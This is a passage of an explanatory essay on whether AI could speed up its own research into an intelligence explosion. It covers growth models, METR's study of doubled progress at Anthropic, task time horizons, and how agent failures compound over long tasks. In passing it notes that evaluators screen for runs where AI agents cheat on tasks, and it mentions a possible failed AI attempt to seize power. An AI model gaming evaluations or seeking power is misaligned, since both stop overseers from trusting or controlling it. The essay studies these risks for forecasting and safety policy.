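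Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on this as mixed. The limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. An experiment on a small model may reveal little about what works on a model a thousand times larger. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and large numbers of AIs doing research might get better at it, since saving compute would be one of the most valuable problems they could work on. Companies have data that could settle the question but mostly don't publish them.

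Some research also needs information that thinking alone can't supply. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its developers can learn from the failures. Collecting those failures takes time, and many people don't want to be test subjects. This argument is a good one about cars, but it applies less well to AI research, where an agent can change some code, run it and find out within hours whether the change helped. So the loop could run quickly inside AI companies while the resulting systems remained poorly tested at jobs done elsewhere. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction between AI research and fields such as biology.

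Tasks that AI can't do would also slow research down. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project takes a tenth as long as before, and improving the AI's part can't shorten it further. If AI does 99%, the project takes a hundredth as long. Automating the last few per cent therefore speeds up a project much more than automating the first fifty. According to Chan and colleagues, an explosion could in principle happen despite such bottlenecks if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough, but there are no good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

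Shortening the wait for training runs is harder than automating any research task. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the example with λ of 0.6 and β of 0.4, each doubling of AI's efficiency after about the 23rd month would have to take less than three months, which is faster than a company can now complete one large training run. Developers can get around this by continuing to improve a model they have already trained, or by finding methods that need less training to reach the same level. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these approaches can go.

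Ord includes this delay in his mathematical model. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that efficiency can reach a vertical asymptote (a date at which the model's curve goes to infinity) only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes three months, only eight fit into two years, and eight finite gains produce a finite result even if each gain is larger than the last. If the generation time keeps shrinking fast enough, infinitely many generations fit into a limited period, and even equal gains from each would add up without limit.

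As far as Ord knows, perhaps nobody in the field believes that AI's abilities will literally become infinite. The asymptote matters because the growth model predicts one whenever λ is greater than β. Real progress might follow that curve for a while, perhaps over an enormous range of abilities, until some limit prevented it. Ord expects that ever-faster growth would probably end when the generation time could get no shorter, so he thinks growth towards an asymptote is somewhat less likely than recent economic models suggest.

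Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for an asymptote. For example, an AI's efficiency could go from 10 to 100 in one year, to 10,000 in the next and to 100 million in the year after. The number of zeros would double each year, which eventually outpaces any exponential curve, but efficiency would still be finite on every date. The standard model can't produce this pattern, because it goes straight from exponential growth to an asymptote as soon as λ exceeds β. But people living through the first few years would find an AI that improved ten-thousandfold in a year about as hard to cope with as one heading for an asymptote. Ord's result rules out the asymptote, but it still allows a takeoff that lasts months.

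### Anthropic's doubled pace

The evidence up to 2025 concerned human research, and whether AI could speed it up much was mostly guesswork. In November 2026 METR published the first detailed outside study of what was happening inside a leading AI company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

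Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of the exact figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score on which Claude Mythos Preview stood out in April. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate is close to the smallest increase Anthropic calculated in April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's smallest figure assumes the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5.

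In July it was still possible to see Mythos Preview as a single step up, after which Anthropic's models went back to the old pace. But outsiders who relied on released models were seeing only part of the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9, and that they are difficult to explain as one step followed by ordinary progress.

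The result depends on how METR did the analysis, and the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. At 1.1 there would be almost nothing to explain. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The tests are also running out of hard questions, and nobody knows how closely the index tracks usefulness on messy work outside the laboratory.

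METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

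Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate r. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. If true, this matters for Erdil's objection, but nobody outside can check it. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

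Anthropic's own account had been close to METR's, though its public wording was more reassuring. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

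The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

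### From twice the progress to ten times the research speed

To double the overall rate of progress, AI would have to speed up researchers much more than twofold, because progress also depends on things that AI hasn't accelerated. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

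Cotra assumes that training compute has kept growing at its old rate, so any faster growth in effective compute must come from better algorithms. If algorithms previously supplied two-thirds of that growth, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If they supplied half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra therefore estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, but she uses a range of 2 to 3 from then on to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

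Her next assumption is that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, and that experiment compute hasn't grown unusually fast. In a model like Greenblatt's with equal weights, labour then has to be multiplied by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine. With Greenblatt's own weights, the range is 3.5 to 7.4. If labour's weight were only one-third, the range would be eight to 27.

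She then allows for ideas getting harder to find, since a company that makes discoveries twice as quickly also uses up the easy ones twice as quickly. Suppose r is 1.5 and hiring used to double the workforce every year, which was enough for 1.5 doublings of efficiency. Keeping up twice that speed, or three doublings a year, requires the workforce to grow fourfold every year. If hiring still only doubles it, the contribution from AI has to double every year to keep progress at its new speed. Anthropic's progress had already been faster for some months, so Cotra suggests that AI must now be multiplying research labour by about ten. She calls this very uncertain and says substantially more or less is plausible.

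Cotra's figure of ten means that each researcher works ten times as fast, as if ten days passed inside Anthropic for every day outside, not that each has nine new colleagues, who would get in one another's way. If a researcher used to spend one hour in five on discussions that AI can't shorten, AI could make that researcher at most five times as fast. A tenfold speedup is possible only if AI also speeds up or replaces nearly all such work.

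Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found little evidence about overall risk in the results, citing the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions and METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Greenblatt had similar doubts about a reported fourfold gain. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he asked what people had been asked and how long they had spent answering. According to the post's full title, he would radically shorten his timelines if the figure were real.

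The amount of code merged is a rough check on productivity that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that even so, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. The increase could easily include a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

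These estimates all put the speed-up at more than a factor of two, but they don't narrow the range much further. Cotra's calculation also shows that doubling the pace is harder than it sounds. Before METR's study, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Tadepalli questions Cotra's assumption about experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers several times as productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips, since each would have had more ideas to test. Suppose software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before. Under Greenblatt's weights, labour must have grown 5.3-fold if there was no extra research compute. If Anthropic also had twice as much research compute as the old trend would have provided, labour only had to triple. If labour and compute grew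 by the same factor, each only had to grow 2.5-fold.

Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below half. His argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do rather than on figures for what it did. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the public evidence doesn't settle how quickly compute for research experiments grew. A planned check of how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities might have provided some evidence, but Anthropic dropped it midway through the study.

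The dispute matters for predicting future progress as well as for explaining the acceleration so far. AI can increase research labour without new chips, but a company needs more chips to increase its research compute. If a large part of the acceleration came from more chips, the software-only loop is weaker than the doubled pace suggests, and limits on research compute would slow progress considerably. Tadepalli draws that conclusion and favours regulations that restrict research compute.

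Another explanation gives AI's own research little role in the speedup. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, points to the earlier acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models. In mid-to-late 2024, the scores of the best models on Epoch's public index began to rise about twice as fast, mostly because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't begin to improve about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its rate of improvement once, at different times. Nostalgebraist questions whether AI researchers caused Anthropic's doubling, because it looks so much like OpenAI's, which came before coding agents were good enough to have caused anything similar.

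On this view, Anthropic simply learned to train reasoning models on a large scale a year after OpenAI did, and then overtook it because it had already been progressing somewhat faster. This would also help explain why METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included every developer. The explanation fits METR's view that non-AI factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but not its guess that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now. METR's judgment should carry more weight because it had access to evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but it is hard to say how much more while that evidence is secret.

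Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff treated AI's help with research as gradual. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he responds to METR's study by saying he now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon do all AI research, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He thinks it only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow.

To explain the difference, he divides the loop into three links. A better model has to supply more research labour, more labour has to produce more research even when compute is scarce, and more research has to produce a better model. The study gives strong evidence for the first link, since a moderate improvement in Anthropic's models apparently led to a large increase in labour. For the second link, it is evidence against the view of some economists that a shortage of experiments would prevent even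 a doubling of the pace. It doesn't rule out Erdil's bottleneck appearing later, when labour has grown a hundredfold and compute hasn't, which Davidson had always considered more plausible. For the third link, if part of the acceleration came from progress being easier, as with the gains from reasoning models, that suggests research is more productive than he had thought.

Even someone who doubts AI's role has reason to take the acceleration seriously. If AI supplied little of the extra labour, ordinary research produced more progress than anyone expected, which strengthens the third link. However, the gains from reasoning models might have been a stroke of luck that researchers can't repeat, in which case they would be weak evidence of how the loop will behave later.

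A doubled pace also doesn't imply that r is above 1. Suppose AI suddenly supplies ten times as much research labour but r is only 0.67. Progress speeds up at once, then slows again as problems get harder faster than the workforce grows. Early on, the curve would look much like the start of an explosion. Cotra notes that simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. Chan and colleagues thought in September that automation could not yet set off an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching that point.

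Anthropic's scores over the next year should help distinguish these possibilities. If Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, its index should keep rising in a straight line at about twice the old rate. If AI's contribution is compounding, the line should bend upwards again without an equally large increase in research compute, and other companies that hand their research to AI should also see a second acceleration. If the line flattens, the cause could be a shortage of experiments, a lack of easy ideas left to try, or scores reaching the top of the tests.

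## Measuring AI by the length of expert work it can do

Anthropic's index can show that AI is improving faster than before, but a score of 162 doesn't show which jobs an AI could do. A more concrete measure is how long a human expert would need to do the work an AI can do. An AI that can do an hour of a researcher's work at a time makes a good assistant, while one that can do six months of it could run much of a project.

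### AGI as a scale

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposes a scale to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI. It defines a t-AGI as a system that does most cognitive tasks better than most human experts who are given time t for each. The time limit applies only to the experts, so a system could take all day over each task and still be a one-hour AGI, as long as its results on most tasks were better than what most experts produce in an hour.

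| Time t | What a t-AGI would do better than most experts |
|---|---|
| One second | Answer trivia questions, recognise objects, predict what happens when someone pushes a string |
| One minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up facts, justify an opinion |
| One hour | Sit exams, diagnose patients, give legal opinions, write short articles |
| One day | Negotiate business deals, develop new apps, run scientific experiments |
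| One month | Found a start-up, supervise a large project, write an operating system, make scientific discoveries |
| One year | Almost everything |

A few projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, take people much longer than a year. Ngo thinks people can nearly always split these projects into parts that someone can do without understanding the whole.

Ngo expects longer tasks to be harder for AI for three reasons. Even people struggle to pursue one aim coherently for months. The longer an AI works on something, the further it gets from the situations it was trained on. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and time, so developers can collect less data. In 2023 he judged that the best systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

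He extends the scale to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working together for a year. He also expects AI to be far better than any person at short tasks by the time it can match experts at long ones. The first 100-hour AGI, for example, would be vastly superhuman at anything that takes an hour.

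A yes-or-no definition of AGI puts an AI that gives sound legal opinions but can't run a law firm in the same category as a pocket calculator. Ngo's scale separates them, and it lets forecasters ask how long AI will take to progress from one-day tasks to one-month tasks. But he doesn't specify what counts as "most" cognitive tasks. An AI that beat experts at 60% of one-day tasks would seem to qualify, even if every business depended on the other 40%. He doubts that the exact meaning of "most experts" matters much, though he thinks AI has to be compared with experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks. He also sets aside how much computing power the AI may use.

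One reader pointed out that experts bring years of learning to a task. A chess grandmaster who looked at a position for one second could have beaten GPT-4, the leading language model at the time. The reader also doubted that all month-long tasks are alike. A person might need a month to summarise a 10,000-page book, and the reader thought AI would probably manage that soon. But the reader had also spent a month or two working out how to design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and had to invent concepts that were nowhere on the internet. The reader thought language models would never do that kind of work. Ngo replied that his scale implies only that AI will master one-month tasks closer together than people would otherwise expect, not that it will master them all at once.

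### METR's time horizon

Nobody has tested an AI on most cognitive tasks, so we don't know exactly where today's systems are on Ngo's scale. METR uses a narrower measure, an AI's time horizon. This is the length of task that the AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the working time an expert needs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR begins with self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, its length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

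Each AI then attempts every task several times: about eight in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and six in more recent ones. Staff look for runs in which the AI cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the horizon, and k measures how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half.

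OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply that k is about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has about an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 27% chance of completing one that takes a full working day. Its chance of success falls below 99% for tasks longer than about half a minute, although METR says it would need many more tasks to measure reliability that high.

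GPT-5's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average across tasks of varying difficulty for it. Of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. The two hours refer to how long the tasks take a human expert. The AI usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

METR also counts a task as long only if people can't easily divide it. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated program can be a long task when each repair exposes the next fault. This doesn't settle whether people could still assemble a month of work from shorter pieces.

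### From two seconds to a working week

METR first published the trend in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes and Chan, 2025), which found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, at about 50 minutes. METR put GPT-2, from February 2019, at two seconds, so the horizon doubled between ten and eleven times in six years. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

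The pace had probably increased by then. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of 210 days over the whole period, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Even so, GPT-5 fell well short of the eight-hour horizon he had thought possible by August 2025.

In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and most of the new figures were within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). But the recent trend looked steeper, with the length of tasks AI could do doubling every three to four months since 2024.

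The new tasks also soon became too easy to measure the best models precisely. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. In March, after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting, it lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, although she didn't take METR's exact number literally.

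In May METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks on which the AI usually fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Once an AI can do nearly all of them, the data are consistent with a horizon of ten hours or fifty.

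METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They include tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, though METR had to estimate many of those times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That rate agrees well with the figure for Mythos Preview, since going from 16 hours in April to 40 in September is 1.3 doublings in five months, or one every 3.8 months.

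### From days to months

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, or 167 hours a month. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings. The table shows how long it would take to reach a month, three months and a year of expert work if the horizon kept doubling at a steady rate.

| Horizon at 50% success | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
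|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| Three months (500 hours) | 5.0 | 35 months | 20 months | 15 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 49 months | 28 months | 21 months |

If we count from Mythos Preview in April 2026, AI would reach a one-month horizon in early 2027 at the fastest of these rates and in spring 2028 at the slowest. If we count from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon in September and assume it doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach one month in spring 2027.

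The starting point is also uncertain. Mythos Preview had 4.3 doublings to go if its true horizon was 8.5 hours, but only 1.6 if it was 55 hours. With a doubling every four months, that would take about 17 months in the first case and about six in the second.

Measurement errors affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. This never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that would move the date of a one-month horizon by about five months. METR leaves out attempts in which people failed, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.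 The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend could be wrong.

A doubling may also not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easy stretch in about 2024, which may explain some of the acceleration that year, but it can't explain why progress continued at a similar pace from one hour to 16. Nobody knows yet whether the stretch from a week to several months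 is easy or hard.

Before METR plotted the curve, people disagreed about its shape. In the discussion below his 2023 post, Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, which is a doubling every five and a half months. He also guessed that AI would not work coherently over several days until about 2029 or 2030. Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate, because he thought AI that was good at all tasks of around half an hour would need only a little more training to handle much longer ones, and would also speed up AI research. AI has reached multi-day software tasks sooner than Ngo guessed. But both forecasts were about nearly all intellectual work, so METR's results can't settle them. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, the doubling time could become even shorter.

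Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate the trend to AI research and conclude that AI will be able to do months-long projects by the middle of 2028. They cite a doubling time of about three months since 2024, but at that rate the horizon would be much longer by then. It would double 8.7 times in the 26 months from April 2026 to June 2028, growing from 16 hours to about 6,500, or more than three working years. If it doubled every four months, it would reach just under nine months of work by June 2028, and if it doubled every five months, about three and a half. Their date therefore allows for a considerable slowdown. An earlier METR study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, said only that AI might match human researchers at such projects in under a decade.

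### Half the time, on tidy tasks

All these dates are based on a 50% success rate, and whether that is good enough depends on how hard the work is to check. Suppose a task takes an expert 40 hours, and the expert lets an AI try first and does the task by hand if it fails. If checking the AI's work takes four hours, the expert spends 24 hours on average. If checking takes 20 hours, the average is 40, so using the AI saves no time. At an 80% success rate, the averages fall to 12 and 28 hours.

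METR's February figures for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% success but about one hour at 80%. Getting from one hour to a working month takes more than seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time in the summer of 2028, about 15 months after it could do so half the time.

METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. The people METR hires have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who knew the project well would be faster, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

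Work that passes an automatic test can still be poor. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed a well-known coding test.

In its November measurements, METR tried to cover work that requires more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by automatically rewarding correct answers. Training a model to choose a research direction this way is much harder, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

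AI's ability varies even among tasks that people can check. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra had the highest mathematics score on Epoch's index but was behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 also fails at some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks, which take experienced researchers hours or days. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons were growing exponentially in those fields too, but from very different levels, and the data were less reliable. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, so there is no single date on which AI will be able to do a month of expert work.

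Ramez Naam thinks the METR trend greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs at real work inside those companies. At 80% success, the METR trend implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because he estimated the METR horizons from scores on Epoch's index and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If the gap stayed the same, AI would be able to do a month of a company's real research almost two years after it could do a month-long task in a test. Naam believes the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

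Tests of real work outside those companies also give reason for caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on its index.

A time horizon also leaves out what the AI costs to run. An AI that succeeded half the time at tasks that take an engineer a week would quickly change how software companies operate if each try cost $200. If each try cost $20,000, few of them would use it, but its time horizon would be the same.

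## Whether many days of work add up to months of work

An AI that can do a day of an engineer's work may not be able to do a month's by working 21 days in a row, because each day adds another chance to fail (Ord 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*). An agent with a 50% chance of getting each day's work right has only a 25% chance of getting two days right in a row.

### A constant chance of failure

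Ord's model assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting the minutes that a human expert would need. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon. If the horizon is h, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them ruins the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

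METR's lower estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is 16 hours. On Ord's formula, an agent with that horizon has an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 71% chance of completing an eight-hour task. A working month of 167 hours is more than ten half-lives, so the agent would have less than a one in a thousand chance of getting through it without failing.

Now suppose a manager splits the month into 21 eight-hour pieces, catches every failure and lets the agent try each piece up to five times. The agent has about a 0.2% chance of failing a given piece all five times, so it finishes the whole month about 96% of the time without being any more capable than before. It needs about 30 attempts on average instead of 21.

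This depends heavily on how many failures the manager catches.

| Failed pieces that the manager catches | Chance that the whole month is right |
|---|---|
| All | 96% |
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 42% |
| Half | 2% |
| None | 0.07% |

Whether days add up to months therefore depends largely on whether people can divide the work and check the pieces. If checking each attempt took two hours, checking 30 would take 60 hours, more than a third of the month of work that the agent was supposed to save. A failure also has to be harmless enough to allow another try, and a failed attempt to seize power might not be.

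The calculation also assumes that every new try has the same 71% chance of success. But GPT-5 always failed at about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon, so retrying those would not have helped. If one piece in twenty were beyond the agent however often it tried, the chance that a month contained no such piece would be only 34%. But the average month would contain about one, so if a person could step in for a day, the agent could do the other twenty days of work.

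### What the measured curves show

Ord's formula fit reasonably well when he proposed it. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a quarter. The formula fits some later models less well. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicts an 80% horizon of 4.7 hours, but METR estimated about one hour.

Human results don't fit a constant failure rate either. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but people still succeeded at more than 20% of tasks that long. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but he also noted that pooling results from people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

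Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's formula. When κ is below 1, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton estimated that κ is between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best agents and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls, with κ typically around 0.6.

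The next table compares three curves for an agent with a 16-hour horizon. METR's curve has the steepness implied by METR's figures for GPT-5. As before, the last column is for a manager who catches every failure and allows five tries.

| Curve | Eight-hour piece | Unbroken month | Month in 21 checked pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's constant rate | 71% | 0.07% | 96% |
| Hamilton's, κ = 0.6 | 63% | 6% | 87% |
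| METR's, k = 0.8 | 64% | 13% | 87% |

The estimated chance of completing an unbroken month of work varies by a factor of nearly 200, depending on the curve. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, and there is little evidence from long tasks to help choose between them. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, and it had timed people on only five of those. The estimates are much closer for a month of work split into checked pieces, because that calculation only needs the success rate on a day's work.

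If the failure rate falls during a task, splitting the work without checking each piece would be worse than leaving it whole, because each new agent would start again at the risky early stage. On Hamilton's curve, the chance that all 21 unchecked pieces of a month's work succeed is less than 0.01%, compared with 6% if the work is done as a single task.

However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these curves can't establish whether the failure rate falls within a task. An agent with a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the rest would complete 48% of 16-hour tasks and 40% of 32-hour tasks. If it had the same constant failure rate on all tasks, completing 48% of 16-hour tasks would mean completing only 23% of 32-hour tasks. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall because the easier tasks make up more of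 the successes as tasks get longer.

Zhao also tested directly whether a step gets harder when it is part of a longer task. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. In a later experiment, Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for the second half as a separate task. The model's error rate fell to about that of the short task. This is good evidence that it helps to divide work and check it halfway, although chains of arithmetic are very different from an engineering project.

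### Learning on the job

Some expert work may not divide into days at all, because it relies on an understanding that takes weeks to build. After a month or two on the new kind of lidar, the reader of Ngo's post knew the design thoroughly. If a colleague suggested a laser with lower peak power, the reader could immediately list the effects on the device's performance and suggest ways to deal with the bad ones, even if nobody had raised the question before.

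Suppose 21 engineers had each spent one day on the lidar and left notes for the next. Each would have spent more of the day reading than the one before. Perhaps none of them would have understood the device well enough to see how a change in the laser affected everything else, and it would be hard to tell from anyone's notes that such a connection had been missed.

Today's AI is in a similar position. Training stores knowledge in a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. The weights normally stay fixed while the model works, so it keeps what it learns during a job only in its context, the text it can take into account at one time, or in files it can reread. The lidar designer doubted that any amount of text could replace knowledge in the weights, and pointed out that no text would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3.

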